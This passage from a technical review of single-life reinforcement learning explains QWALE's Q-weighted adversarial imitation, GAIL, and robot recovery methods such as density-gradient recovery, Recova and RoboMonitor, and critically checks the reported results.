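The policy can deteriorate independently of the Q-values. Some algorithms keep training a model to imitate the actions in the replay buffer. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) report in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that once the recorded data are gone, this model starts to imitate the agent's own recent, narrow experience and forgets the rest. They froze the model so that it kept proposing actions from its original repertoire, and used updated Q-values to choose among them. On a task with two cubes, the final success rate was 85%, compared with 40% when imitation continued. This worked only with models that can represent several quite different actions for the same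 state. Performance still collapsed with a Gaussian policy, the single-peaked kind that SAC normally uses. A frozen repertoire might also lack actions the new environment requires, such as steering hard downwards while moving right.

All of these remedies were developed with resets available. Zhou, Peng and colleagues used random resets on the robot arm, and their kitchen episodes lasted at most 280 steps in the main comparison. An agent that trained there for 200,000 steps, the length of one full attempt in Chen and colleagues' work, would be reset at least 700 times. Islam and colleagues fine-tuned for a million steps on similar episodic tasks. In Dong and colleagues' method, several policies take turns in the environment. Without resets, each policy would have to start wherever the previous one got stuck.

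Resets also limit the harm from a temporary loss of skill. Even with the warm-up, performance dipped at the start of fine-tuning before it recovered, and freezing the policy for the first 10,000 or 30,000 steps only postponed the dip. With resets, the agent fails some episodes during the dip, but the next one still begins in a familiar state. In a single life, the agent may spend the dip moving away from familiar states, and the skill it recovers may not be useful where it ends up.

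Farrahi and Mahmood tested remedies on agents that ran without timed resets, but these agents learned from scratch. They suspected that a few states with very high Q-values were keeping the agent in place. For example, a simulated ant-like robot pressed itself against a wall and stopped moving. Layer normalisation, which evens out the Q-network's estimates by rescaling its internal signals, recovered the lost performance on both simulated tasks where they tried it. On a real robot arm, it led to an emergency stop every time. The simulator also still returned the ant to its starting position whenever it rolled onto its back.

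## Rewarding the agent for returning to good familiar states

A fine-tuned agent that has strayed from its prior data gets no reward for returning to familiar states. Chen and colleagues add one with *Q-weighted adversarial learning* (QWALE), a method adapted from an older technique for imitating experts. QWALE gives the agent a bonus at every step, which is larger when the agent's current state resembles the prior data, and larger still when it resembles the prior states with the highest Q-values.

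### Imitation with a discriminator

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) studies how an agent can learn a task from recordings of an expert, without a reward or the chance to ask the expert for more data. The simplest approach is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It tends to need a lot of data, because small errors take the policy into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors. The paper's alternative, GAIL, compares the states the policy visits with those the expert visited.

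The comparison uses the *occupancy measure*,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

a discounted count of how often policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. No two policies have the same occupancy measure, so a policy that matches the expert's must be the expert's policy.

In practice there are only samples of what the expert did. GAIL therefore trains a *discriminator* $D$, a classifier that takes a state and an action and outputs a number between 0 and 1. In the convention of Chen and colleagues, a high output means that the pair probably came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention.) The discriminator and the policy then pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

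$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda \mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

The discriminator raises the objective by outputting values near 1 for the expert's pairs and near 0 for the agent's. The policy lowers it by visiting pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The last term is a bonus for randomness, like the one in SAC.

For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is $D^* = \rho_E / (\rho_E + \rho_\pi)$, a formula that *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020) gives in its account of GAIL. If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the agent does, $D^*$ is 0.75 there. Putting $D^*$ into the objective leaves, apart from a constant and the randomness bonus, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the agent's behaviour and the expert's:

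$$D_{\text{JS}}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) = \text{KL}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, m) + \text{KL}(\rho_E \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\rho_\pi + \rho_E).$$

Here $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when $p$ puts probability where $q$ has little. If the occupancy measures are scaled to sum to 1, $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 when the agent and expert behave identically and reaches its maximum of $2 \log 2 \approx 1.39$ when they have no state-action pair in common.

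Training repeatedly runs the policy, updates the discriminator on the new experience, and updates the policy by reinforcement learning with the discriminator's output as the reward. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. With a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioral cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

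GAIL needs few demonstrations but many steps in the environment, about as many as it took to train the experts from rewards. That is too many for a single-life agent. Chen and colleagues run GAIL on top of SAC, which can reuse old transitions from its replay buffer. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) had already combined a discriminator with this kind of reuse.

### Why plain imitation falls short

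GAIL assumes its data come from an expert. Most of the single-life prior data come from half-trained agents, so an agent that imitated them faithfully would also copy their detours and failures.

GAIL also weights all of its data equally, which is a drawback even when the data are perfect. On the point-mass task, an expert crossing from (0, 0) to (100, 0) spends as many steps near x = 10 as near x = 90, and the agent has to divide its time the same way to match the expert's distribution. This suits a policy that will run many times and must handle the whole route. But an agent that the wind has blown off course needs to rejoin the route only once, and GAIL's reward is no higher for rejoining it near the goal than near the start.

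### Deriving the weights

QWALE keeps the discriminator and changes the distribution that the agent should match. The new target should favour actions that lead to success, but it should stay close to the prior data. Chen and colleagues take the solution from relative entropy policy search, a method from 2010 that maximises reward within a limited distance of existing data:

$$\max_\rho \; \mathbb{E}_\rho[r(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\beta) \le \epsilon,$$

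where $\rho_\beta$ is the distribution of states and actions in the prior data. Two further constraints make $\rho$ a distribution that some policy could produce. It has to sum to 1, and it has to be consistent with the dynamics:

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\rho_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

In words, the agent can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives there from somewhere else.

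The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. Call the price $V(s)$ for the dynamics constraint at state $s$, $\eta$ for the KL limit and $\lambda$ for the sum. At the solution, a small change in any $\rho(s,a)$ brings no gain, so

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')] - V(s) - \eta\left(\log\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\rho_\beta(s,a)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0.$$

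The first two terms are a reward plus a discounted value of the next state, which is the form of a Q-value. Writing them as $Q(s,a)$ and solving for $\rho$ gives

$$\rho^*(s,a) \propto \rho_\beta(s,a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\eta}\right).$$

Chen and colleagues leave out $\eta$, which amounts to setting it to 1. In general, $\eta$ depends on the limit $\epsilon$. When the limit is tight, $\eta$ is large and the exponential is nearly constant, so the target is just the prior data, as in GAIL. A loose limit makes $\eta$ small and concentrates the target on the best actions.

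The agent has no samples from $\rho^*$, but it can reweight the samples it has. An average over $\rho^*$ equals, up to a constant, an average over the prior data in which each transition has weight $\exp(Q - V)$. The objective is therefore GAIL's with one extra factor:

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\beta}\!\left[e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)} \log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))].$$

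In practice, QWALE replaces $V(s)$ with a number $b$ that is the same for every transition in an update. Chen and colleagues follow an earlier algorithm in this and present $b$ as an implementation detail, but the method depends on a preference for states near the goal, and that preference comes from $b$ rather than from the derivation. The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ measures how much better one action is than the usual action *in the same state*. Along an optimal path, every action is the best one available, so the difference is about zero and every step gets about the same weight, which is the problem QWALE was supposed to remove. With a common $b$, a step near the goal gets a higher weight than a step near the start because its Q-value is higher.

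The derivation also assumes a single environment. The prior data follow the source dynamics, so the agent may be unable to reproduce them in the target environment. On the point mass, the wind prevents the agent from moving along the line from start to goal with the old action (1, 0), but the agent can still reach the states on that line if it also steers downwards. QWALE's discriminator therefore takes only the state as input, not the action.

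### The algorithm

The discriminator $q_\phi(\text{prior} \mid s)$ estimates the probability that a state comes from the prior data. Training minimises

$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{prior}}}\!\left[e^{Q(s,a) - b} \log q_\phi(\text{prior} \mid s)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{online}}}\!\left[\log q_\phi(\text{online} \mid s)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{online}}$ holds the transitions of the attempt so far. This is the usual loss for a two-class classifier, apart from the weight on the prior data. The Q-values in the weight come from a frozen copy of the pretrained Q-function, rescaled so that they run from 0 to 1. The baseline $b$ is the Q-value of the agent's current state and action, $Q(s_t, a_t)$, which saves Chen and colleagues from having to tune it.

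Before the attempt, the agent needs the prior data and a pretrained Q-function. A pretrained policy is optional. The attempt starts with an empty store of online transitions, and the agent repeats these steps, as Chen and colleagues list them, until it completes the task:

1. Choose an action with the current policy, and observe the reward $r_t$ and the next state.
2. Add the transition to the online store.
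3. Update the discriminator with one gradient step on $L(\phi)$.
4. Replace each reward with $r'(s) = r(s) - \log(1 - q_\phi(\text{prior} \mid s))$.
5. Update the policy and a second, trainable copy of the Q-function with SAC, using the new rewards on both prior and online transitions.

Unreliable value estimates in unfamiliar states mislead a fine-tuned agent. The frozen Q-function's estimates are also unreliable there, but this is much less of a problem because the weights compare its values for familiar states in the prior data. An unfamiliar state can affect only $b$, which scales all the weights by the same factor.

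The bonus also makes overestimates in the trainable Q-function less of a problem. With a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, no true value exceeds 1, so an unfamiliar state with an estimate of 0.8 looks very attractive. With a bonus of about 0.7 at every familiar step, the values of familiar states can grow into the tens, so an old overestimate of 0.8 no longer stands out. These values probably grow quickly, because most transitions in the early updates come from the prior data and include the bonus.

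### A worked example

With the weighted loss, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(s) = \frac{w\,\rho_\beta(s)}{w\,\rho_\beta(s) + \rho_\pi(s)},$$

where $w$ is the weight of the state. The bonus $-\log(1 - D^*)$ then simplifies to $\log\!\left(1 + w\,\rho_\beta(s)/\rho_\pi(s)\right)$.

Suppose three states from the prior data have rescaled Q-values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the agent has visited each exactly as often as it appears in the prior data. Suppose also that the agent's current state has a Q-value of 0.5, so $b = 0.5$.

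| Q-value | Weight $e^{Q-b}$ | Discriminator output | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.49 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

GAIL would give a reward of 0.69 in all three states. QWALE's reward is about 65% higher in the best state than in the worst, which gives the agent an incentive to move on towards the goal after it has returned to familiar states.

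If the agent reaches the state with Q-value 0.9, $b$ rises to 0.9 and the three bonuses fall to 0.40, 0.51 and 0.69, keeping the same order. Raising $b$ shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so the best of the three states always has twice the weight of the worst. Chen and colleagues instead explain the baseline as giving small weights to data worse than the current state, so that the agent always has an incentive to improve. They also describe a change in $b$ as adding a constant to the reward, which is roughly right when the bonus is large. When the bonus is small, the change multiplies it.

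QWALE rescales the Q-values to between 0 and 1, so the largest weight is at most $e$ (about 2.7) times the smallest. This limits how much a state's value can affect its bonus. How often the state occurs in the prior data can easily have a larger effect. For example, a half-trained agent may have recorded many steps near its start and few near its goal. If a poor state occurs three times as often as an excellent one in that data, and the agent has visited both equally often in its single life, the poor state gets the higher bonus.

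The agent's own visits to a state, by contrast, lower the bonus there. In the state with Q-value 0.9, the bonus drops from 0.91 to 0.55, the level of the worst state, once the agent has visited it about twice as often as the prior data did. At ten times as often, the bonus is 0.14. This discourages the agent from settling in one familiar place, but it can also push the agent away from a good position where it has spent too long trying to finish the task.

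### Far from the data

A perfect discriminator would not help an agent outside the familiar region tell which direction leads back. Where there is no prior data, $\rho_\beta$ is zero, so $D^*$ and the bonus are also zero, whether the agent is one step outside the region or a hundred. The problem is worse with a finite dataset, because an agent in a continuous environment almost never returns to exactly a recorded state. Ho and Ermon similarly point out that exact matching would prevent a policy from ever visiting state-action pairs missing from the samples.

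*Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) states that GAIL's objective equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a constant, if the discriminator has infinite capacity. QWALE depends on its discriminator falling short of this ideal, because the score has to decrease gradually with distance from the data so that a step in the right direction raises the bonus a little.

Chen and colleagues encourage this by using a small discriminator network, with a single hidden layer of 128 units, and by training it with *mixup*, which blends pairs of examples together with their labels. A point halfway between a prior state and one of the agent's recent states gets a label halfway between the two classes, which trains the discriminator's output to change gradually from one to the other.

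The formula for the bonus, $-\log(1-D)$, makes it nearly flat when the agent is far from the good familiar states. As the discriminator's output $D$ rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the bonus rises by only 0.009. The common alternative, $\log D$, would rise by 2.3 over the same range, but it falls without limit as $D$ approaches zero, where a lost agent starts. Chen and colleagues chose the flatter form to make learning more stable, following MEDAL, the practice method of Sharma and colleagues.

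The available evidence suggests that the reward's slope was good enough on the two simplest tasks. Chen and colleagues plot one QWALE attempt on the mug task and one on the point mass, coloured by reward, and the reward rises gradually as the mug or the point approaches its goal. The states in these tasks consist of at most 12 numbers, mostly positions. It is an open question whether a discriminator would give an equally smooth signal from the camera images of a robot under rubble.

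Even a well-shaped reward only indicates which states are better. The agent still has to find out which actions lead to them, and actions that worked before may not work in a changed environment. Ho and Ermon list this need to search for actions as a general weakness of GAIL, which explores randomly to find those that bring it closer to the expert.

### A bonus that ends with the task

The bonus is always positive, so an agent can keep collecting it for as long as the attempt continues. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the resulting problem *survival bias*, in which the agent may loop to collect rewards and never complete the task. Suppose a discriminator gives a reward of 1 for each expert action and 0 for any other. With a discount factor of 0.99, completing a ten-step task gives a total discounted reward of a little under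 10, while alternating forever between one expert step and one step back gives about 50.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* attributes the problem to the usual methods implicitly giving zero reward after an episode ends. It reports that the reward $-\log(1-D)$ works well in environments where the agent should survive as long as possible. In a single-life task, the agent should instead finish early.

By this reasoning, a QWALE agent might do better to hover beside the goal than to reach it, because a single task reward of 1 is worth less than two or three steps of bonus. Two things probably reduce this danger. Hovering in one place lowers the bonus there, as in the worked example. The agent also never experiences losing its bonus, because its first success is its last step, so it would not learn that success ends the bonus unless the prior data mark success as an ending.

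### Results on the four tasks

Chen and colleagues compared QWALE with two versions of GAIL, one whose discriminator takes only states as input and one that also takes actions. All three began with the same kind of pretrained policy and Q-values as the fine-tuned SAC agents, and used the same imperfect prior data. The last column of the table can be calculated from the published means because each failure counts as 200,000 steps.

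| Task | Method | Successes out of 10 | Mean steps | Median steps | Mean steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | GAIL, states | 8 | 83,200 | 75,600 | 54,000 |
| | GAIL, states and actions | 7 | 61,500 | 2,400 | 2,100 |
| | QWALE | 9 | 44,400 | 8,900 | 27,000 |
| Point mass | GAIL, states | 5 | 100,900 | 101,900 | 1,800 |
| | GAIL, states and actions | 3 | 140,400 | 200,000 | 1,300 |
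| | QWALE | 8 | 61,000 | 1,700 | 26,000 |
| Cheetah | GAIL, states | 7 | 99,200 | 77,400 | 56,000 |
| | GAIL, states and actions | 8 | 102,000 | 85,600 | 78,000 |
| | QWALE | 10 | 74,300 | 68,900 | 74,000 |
| Kitchen | GAIL, states | 6 | 111,300 | 122,100 | 52,000 |
| | GAIL, states and actions | 5 | 127,800 | 189,100 | 56,000 |
| | QWALE | 8 | 79,900 | 59,300 | 50,000 |

Across the four tasks, QWALE succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts. GAIL succeeded in 26 when given only states and in 23 when also given actions, and plain fine-tuning succeeded in 19. So a reward for resembling the prior data helps even without QWALE's weights, except in the kitchen, where neither version of GAIL succeeded more often than fine-tuning. The kitchen task's own reward already gives some guidance to an agent that has strayed from familiar states.

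The comparison between QWALE and state-only GAIL comes closest to isolating the effect of the weights, because both discriminators receive the same information. But it can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the baseline $b$. The baseline changes with the agent's progress, which changes the overall size of the bonus, and GAIL has no equivalent.

QWALE leads mainly because it succeeds more often. On the point mass, five state-only GAIL agents succeeded almost at once, taking about 9,000 steps in total, and the rest never did. QWALE's median implies that six of its agents also finished early, within 3,400 steps. Two more succeeded much later, taking about 200,000 steps between them, and two failed.

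The early successes on the point mass were probably recoveries from moderate drift. An agent can descend against the wind by only about 0.15 units per step, and its networks begin to change at step 1,000. At least five QWALE agents finished by about step 1,700, so they can't have been more than roughly 110 units above the goal when they began to learn, short of the upper edge at 200.

### Checking the claims

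Chen and colleagues write that QWALE has the lowest mean and median number of steps and the most successes on every task. Their table supports the claims about means and successes. QWALE's mean is 25% to 40% lower than that of the next best method in that table, which fits their stated range of 20% to 40%. In a separate table, however, SAC without any pretraining equals QWALE's 8 successes on the point mass.

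The claim about medians is wrong for the mug task, where the median is 8,900 steps for QWALE, 2,400 for GAIL with actions, and 1,500 for fine-tuning with a cloning loss. The difference would matter for a robot with a small battery. If the limit had been 8,000 steps, GAIL with actions would have completed the task in at least six of its ten attempts and QWALE in at most five. Only the mug's starting position changes in this task, so the old actions remain useful, and an agent rewarded for copying them reaches the goal quickly when it succeeds, though it fails more often than QWALE.

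The abstract reports that methods based on distribution matching are "20-60% more successful", a figure Chen and colleagues also gave in the earlier workshop version. No single comparison in the tables produces that range. QWALE's success rate is 20 to 70 percentage points higher than that of fine-tuning. QWALE also has 12.5% to 60% more successes than the better version of GAIL on each task.

The paper's conclusion slightly understates QWALE's results. It states that no algorithm achieved complete success, but this is true only of the four tasks taken together. On the cheetah task, all ten QWALE runs reached the finish.

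### Starting from demonstrations

Chen and colleagues also compared the three methods on the mug and point mass tasks using untrained agents, with a few demonstrations as prior data. This is closer to the setting GAIL was designed for.

Both versions of GAIL then solved the mug task consistently. GAIL with actions did especially badly on the point mass. Its discriminator rewards the demonstrator's actions, which no longer work in the wind. QWALE matched or beat both versions on both tasks. Better data improved the results of both GAIL and QWALE.

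The comparison was not quite even, because QWALE still used the frozen Q-function from the earlier pretraining, while GAIL had only the demonstrations. The experiment therefore doesn't show how QWALE would perform with a few demonstrations and no pretrained Q-function.

Chen and colleagues mention that the Q-values could also come from offline reinforcement learning or from *Monte Carlo estimation*, which uses the total rewards that followed each recorded step. Monte Carlo estimation is easy for a successful demonstration with a single reward at the end. A step that comes $k$ steps before success has the value $\gamma^k$, so the weights would favour the later parts of each demonstration. The method fails for recordings that never reach the goal, because all their steps would get a value of zero.

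### Limitations and later work

Besides the remaining failures, Chen and colleagues name the need for pretraining as a limitation, because some applications will have only recordings. They also want tests with larger differences between the two environments. QWALE relies on the reward and the form of the state staying the same. If the rescue robot had to fetch a different object, the frozen Q-function would give the highest weights to states near the old one. If the robot had a new sensor, the discriminator could not compare the robot's states with the prior data.

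On their project page, Chen and colleagues describe distribution matching as only one possible class of approaches and QWALE as a baseline for later algorithms. No independent group appears to have published a replication. Members of the same group later tested a different method for the single-life setting in *Adapt On-the-Go* (Chen, Chada and colleagues, 2023), both in simulation and on a real four-legged robot. Like QWALE, this method combines value estimates with a classifier trained on prior data, but it uses them to choose among several behaviours the robot has already learned rather than to add a bonus to the reward.

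## Separate recovery policies, and when going back is the wrong move

QWALE changes an agent's reward to bring it back to familiar states, so the agent has to learn from the new reward how to get there. Another approach leaves the task policy alone and switches control to a second mechanism whenever the state is unfamiliar. If engineers prepare that mechanism before the attempt, the agent can use it from the first step.

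Current robot policies could benefit from help with recovery. *RoboRecover* (2026) tested six of them on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. All six completed at least 85% of the tasks from standard starting positions. When they took over mid-task, from scenes that earlier actions had disturbed, the best completed only 64.4%, although the tasks and instructions were the same. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) sets a similar test, in which a policy has up to 520 steps to finish a task from a failed state.

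### Following the density of the data

*Back to the Manifold* (Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) presents an early version of this approach. The manifold is the region that the training states occupy. The paper's robot arm observes its surroundings only through a camera, and each action shifts its gripper a little in three dimensions. The task policy comes from behavioural cloning on human demonstrations. To recover, the robot must determine which shift of the gripper would make the camera image more like the training images.

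The researchers solve this with an encoder $E$, a neural network that turns an image $s$ into a point $z$ with three coordinates. They train it to satisfy

$$E(T(s,a)) = E(s) + a,$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the image after action $a$. If the gripper moves 2 cm to the left, the point must also move 2 cm to the left. Training minimises the squared error $\|E(s') - E(s) - a\|^2$ over recorded steps. Six recordings of the arm moving around its workspace and handling an object, 1,741 steps in all, were enough. The encoder learned to ignore the object, so $z$ is in effect the position of the gripper.

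A second network estimates how densely the demonstrations cover each point, as a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves:

$$\rho(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \mathcal{N}(z; \mu_i, \sigma_i).$$

This network receives the image from the start of the trial, which shows where the object is, and an indicator of whether the gripper is holding something. It doesn't receive the current image, because that image shows the gripper and the network could simply place all the density there.

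The recovery action follows the gradient of the density, the direction in which it rises fastest:

$$\pi_R(s) = \eta \, \nabla_z\, \rho(E(s)),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With most encoders, this gradient would be a direction in an abstract space, and the robot would still have to work out how to move that way. Here a step in $z$ is a movement of the gripper, so the robot can execute it directly. The final action is a blend,

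$$\tilde{\pi}(s) = \bar{\rho}\,\pi(s) + (1 - \bar{\rho})\,\pi_R(s), \qquad \bar{\rho} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\rho(z) + \varepsilon)/\tau}},$$

which gives more weight to the task policy $\pi$ where the density is high. The published settings, $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\tau = 0.5$, don't fit this formula. A density is never negative, so the recovery action would never get more than 2% of the weight. The experiments presumably used the logarithm of the density, or subtracted the offset instead of adding it.

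In the main task, a real robot had to pick up a small container and drop it into a larger one, after 120 demonstrations. The basic test had 20 trials.

| Test | Task policy alone | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and drop | 25% | 55% |
| Training actions shifted by one step | 0% | 50% |
| Gripper displaced at the start | 10% | 70% |
| Pushing the container instead | 20% | 25% |

The third row is closest to the single-life problem, because the robot has to return from a place it did not choose. For that test, the researchers put the container where the task policy could succeed if left undisturbed. With recovery, the robot grasped it every time.

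Recovery made almost no difference on the pushing task. One possible reason is that the container moves throughout the task, while the density network receives the container's starting position but not its current one. The network may therefore guide the gripper back to a path the container has already left.

The gradient of a bell-shaped curve also shrinks quickly with distance from the centre. It is about 18 times weaker at three standard deviations than at one, and about 30,000 times weaker at five. Without a correction, the recovery action nearly vanishes when the robot is farthest from the data, much as QWALE's bonus flattens out there.

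### Moving the objects back too

A gripper in a familiar position is of little use if the bottle it should grasp is on an unfamiliar part of the table. *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning* (Gao, Li and Figueroa, 2024) therefore applies the density gradient to the objects. Software estimates an object's position and orientation from the camera image, and the method assigns it *keypoints*, which are points that stay fixed relative to the object. For each keypoint, the method fits a density to all the positions that keypoint occupied in the demonstrations.

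If the average density at the keypoints falls below a threshold, the recovery policy takes over completely. It computes the gradient at every keypoint and averages the results into a direction in which to move the object. It keeps only the direction of each gradient and sets the length by a separate rule, which counters the fading described above by giving longer steps where the gradient is weak. A simple planner turns the averaged direction into a short path for the object, and delays the path until the gripper is close enough to move the object.

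The robot still needs to know which arm movements push or carry an object along a given path. It learns this from the original demonstrations, with every movement expressed relative to the object's position. A push at one end of the table then looks the same as a push at the other, so the robot can use the same movements in places the demonstrations didn't cover.

Gao and colleagues recorded demonstrations in only one part of the workspace and then placed the object elsewhere. Adding a recovery policy raised success from 10% to 93% on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, and from 0% to 80% on a simulated task of putting a square part over a peg. On a real task with a bottle, success rose from 0% to 70%, higher than the task policy's 60% in the familiar area. Recovery can therefore make up for the task policy's weaknesses even in the familiar area, perhaps because it pulls the bottle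 towards the places where demonstrations are most frequent.

These gains are much larger than those of Reichlin and colleagues, but the tests suit the method, because an object that has moved to the other side of a table still responds to a push in the same way. The method also needs a model of each object, and the objects must be rigid, so it can't handle cloth or a hinged door. Neither it nor the earlier method learns during the trial, so the robot would not adjust if pushes began to have a different effect.

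### Recovery skills and failure monitors in 2026

A scene can look familiar and still block the task. If a ring catches on the tip of a peg, every object is close to where it should be, but the next ring can't go on. In *Recova*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) aim for a *workable* scene, one from which the task policy can continue, rather than a statistically familiar one.

Recova trains one policy to follow task instructions and a separate one to follow recovery instructions, such as "push the stuck ring down". A recovery instruction describes the fault without mentioning the task, so the robot can reuse the skill wherever the same fault occurs. A coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) finds useful skills without breaking anything by rebuilding the workstation in simulation, trying the task there, and developing corrections for its failures. It developed 25 skills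 for four real tasks.

On the real robot, a vision-language model monitors four cameras while the task policy runs. Every 10 seconds, it checks whether to intervene and, if so, selects a recovery instruction. The recovery policy then has 50 seconds to carry it out. Afterwards, the model compares the scene with images from the start. If the scene is ready for another try, the arm returns to its home pose and the task policy begins again. The check accepts any arrangement equivalent to the initial one, so in practice a "workable" state can still be one much like the start.

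Recova calls a person in four situations:

- The task has stalled, but nothing in the scene is out of place.
- The recovery policy has no training on the instruction the monitor chose.
- The recovery does not pass the check within 50 seconds.
- The monitor has intervened twice in a row without the robot completing the task, even if both recoveries worked.

In a single-life attempt, nobody would answer these calls.

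With 20 trials on each of the four tasks, the original task policy succeeded in 23.8% of trials. After further training on robot experience, including human demonstrations, it succeeded in 77.5%. Adding the recovery skills raised the number of successes from 62 to 70 of the 80 trials, or 87.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better task policy. The skills helped most with stacking rings and packing a pencil box, where one misplaced piece blocks everything after it.

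The robot also needed less human help as data accumulated. On one task, people took over in 7 of 8 episodes in the first round of data collection and in none of 7 in the fourth. There were few episodes, and the robot was repeating one task at the same workstations. The results are good evidence that a robot can learn to correct its common mistakes, but they offer little evidence about how it would handle faults that first appear during its only attempt.

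Recovery depends on noticing the failure. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that receives the task instruction and recent camera images, and estimates which phase the task has reached, whether something has failed and whether the task is complete. If it detects a failure, a separate program starts a recovery behaviour that engineers defined in advance.

In 40 real trials, a robot with two arms had to pack a reel into a container. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of those 15. It completed 35 trials and never started an unnecessary recovery. In 40 trials of a simulated sorting task, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures, and the robot recovered from all 11 and completed 39 trials. In both tests, the number of incomplete trials equals the number of failures that the system missed or could not repair, so each such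 failure probably left one trial incomplete. The real robot had five such failures, three of which the monitor missed.

The system never calls a person, and the researchers leave the question of when it should to future work. It learned from labelled recordings of the same tasks, so it detects known kinds of failure, but a robot under rubble may meet failures that nobody has labelled.

### Old states are not all worth returning to

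A recovery mechanism that steers the agent toward familiar states works only if the agent does well once it gets there, which is doubtful when the data come from partially trained agents.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, object to earlier methods that guide an agent back to all familiar states alike. Their own method, SCAS, trains the return before deployment. It adds noise to a recorded state $s$ to imitate an unfamiliar one, then trains the policy to choose an action that leads from there to a good recorded successor $s'$. The target distribution is

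$$N^*(s' \mid s) \propto e^{\alpha V(s')}\, N(s' \mid s),$$

where $N(s' \mid s)$ describes how often $s'$ followed $s$ in the data. With $\alpha = 0$, the agent returns to familiar states regardless of their value. Larger values of $\alpha$ favour the better ones.

In the experiments, learning went worse with $\alpha = 0$ than with a fairly large $\alpha$, although $\alpha = 10$ was too large. SCAS also beat two earlier methods that ignore value, with a total score of 810 against 715 and 607 on twelve datasets of simulated movement. These methods differ from SCAS in other ways, so the comparison between values of $\alpha$ is better evidence that the weighting matters.

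QWALE's weights are based on the same idea. But in both methods the values apply to the environment that produced the data, so a state that was excellent there can become useless when the environment changes.

### Deciding whether to go back or go on

Even when the familiar state is good, the agent may fail to reach it. Suppose the return works with probability $p_{\text{return}}$, the task policy then succeeds with probability $p_{\text{familiar}}$, and it would succeed with probability $p_{\text{continue}}$ if it simply carried on. Leaving time aside, going back is worthwhile only if

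$$p_{\text{return}} \times p_{\text{familiar}} > p_{\text{continue}}.$$

The results of *RoboRecover* suggest this condition can be hard to meet. Its best policy finished 64.4% of the disturbed tasks by carrying on. To do as well, a return would have to work at least 64% of the time even if the policy always succeeded from a familiar state, and 76% of the time if it succeeded from there in 85% of cases. These figures are averages, and a single-life agent needs an estimate for the particular scene it is in.

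*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a signal that could help an agent decide whether to go back. Recent policies often cope with brief and mild unfamiliarity, so the method checks for images that stay unfamiliar over time and for high uncertainty about the next action. An agent in an unfamiliar state whose policy still clearly favours one action would have some reason to go on. The signal isn't sufficient, because a policy can be certain and wrong. In four situations, the agent also needs information that neither familiarity nor the policy's certainty provides.

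**The known route is blocked.** Suppose the rescue robot remembers a corridor leading to the object, but a slab now blocks the far end. The entrance is familiar and its old Q-value is high. The robot drives up to the slab and gets stuck. The recovery mechanism takes it back to the entrance, and the task policy drives it to the slab again. Neither the density nor the old Q-values change between rounds, so the robot could repeat this loop for the whole attempt.

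To break the loop, the robot needs a record of where it has already failed. It could also compare how it actually moved with how it expected to move. If it repeatedly drives its wheels forward and stays in place every time, its old experience is wrong at that spot, and it should look for another way. Some of Recova's skills already change the approach instead of restoring the scene, for example by opening an oven from another direction.

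In *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026), a robot that fails leaves the scene as it is and returns only its arm to the starting pose. Before trying again, it updates its policy to make the actions followed by the largest drops in estimated value less likely. With up to five tries, it succeeded in 63.4% of trials on six simulated tasks, compared with 47.0% for the original policy and 59.1% for simple retries without an update. Most of the gain therefore came from retrying. Retrying without an update can work when a grasp narrowly misses, because the next grasp will be slightly different, but it would not help with a slab.

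**Success lies outside the prior data.** The kitchen task of Chen and colleagues is a mild example, because only its start, with both doors open, is clearly unfamiliar. The finish is probably familiar, since closing the only open door in the source environment also left both doors closed. Returning to a familiar state from the start means closing a door, which is also progress on the task.

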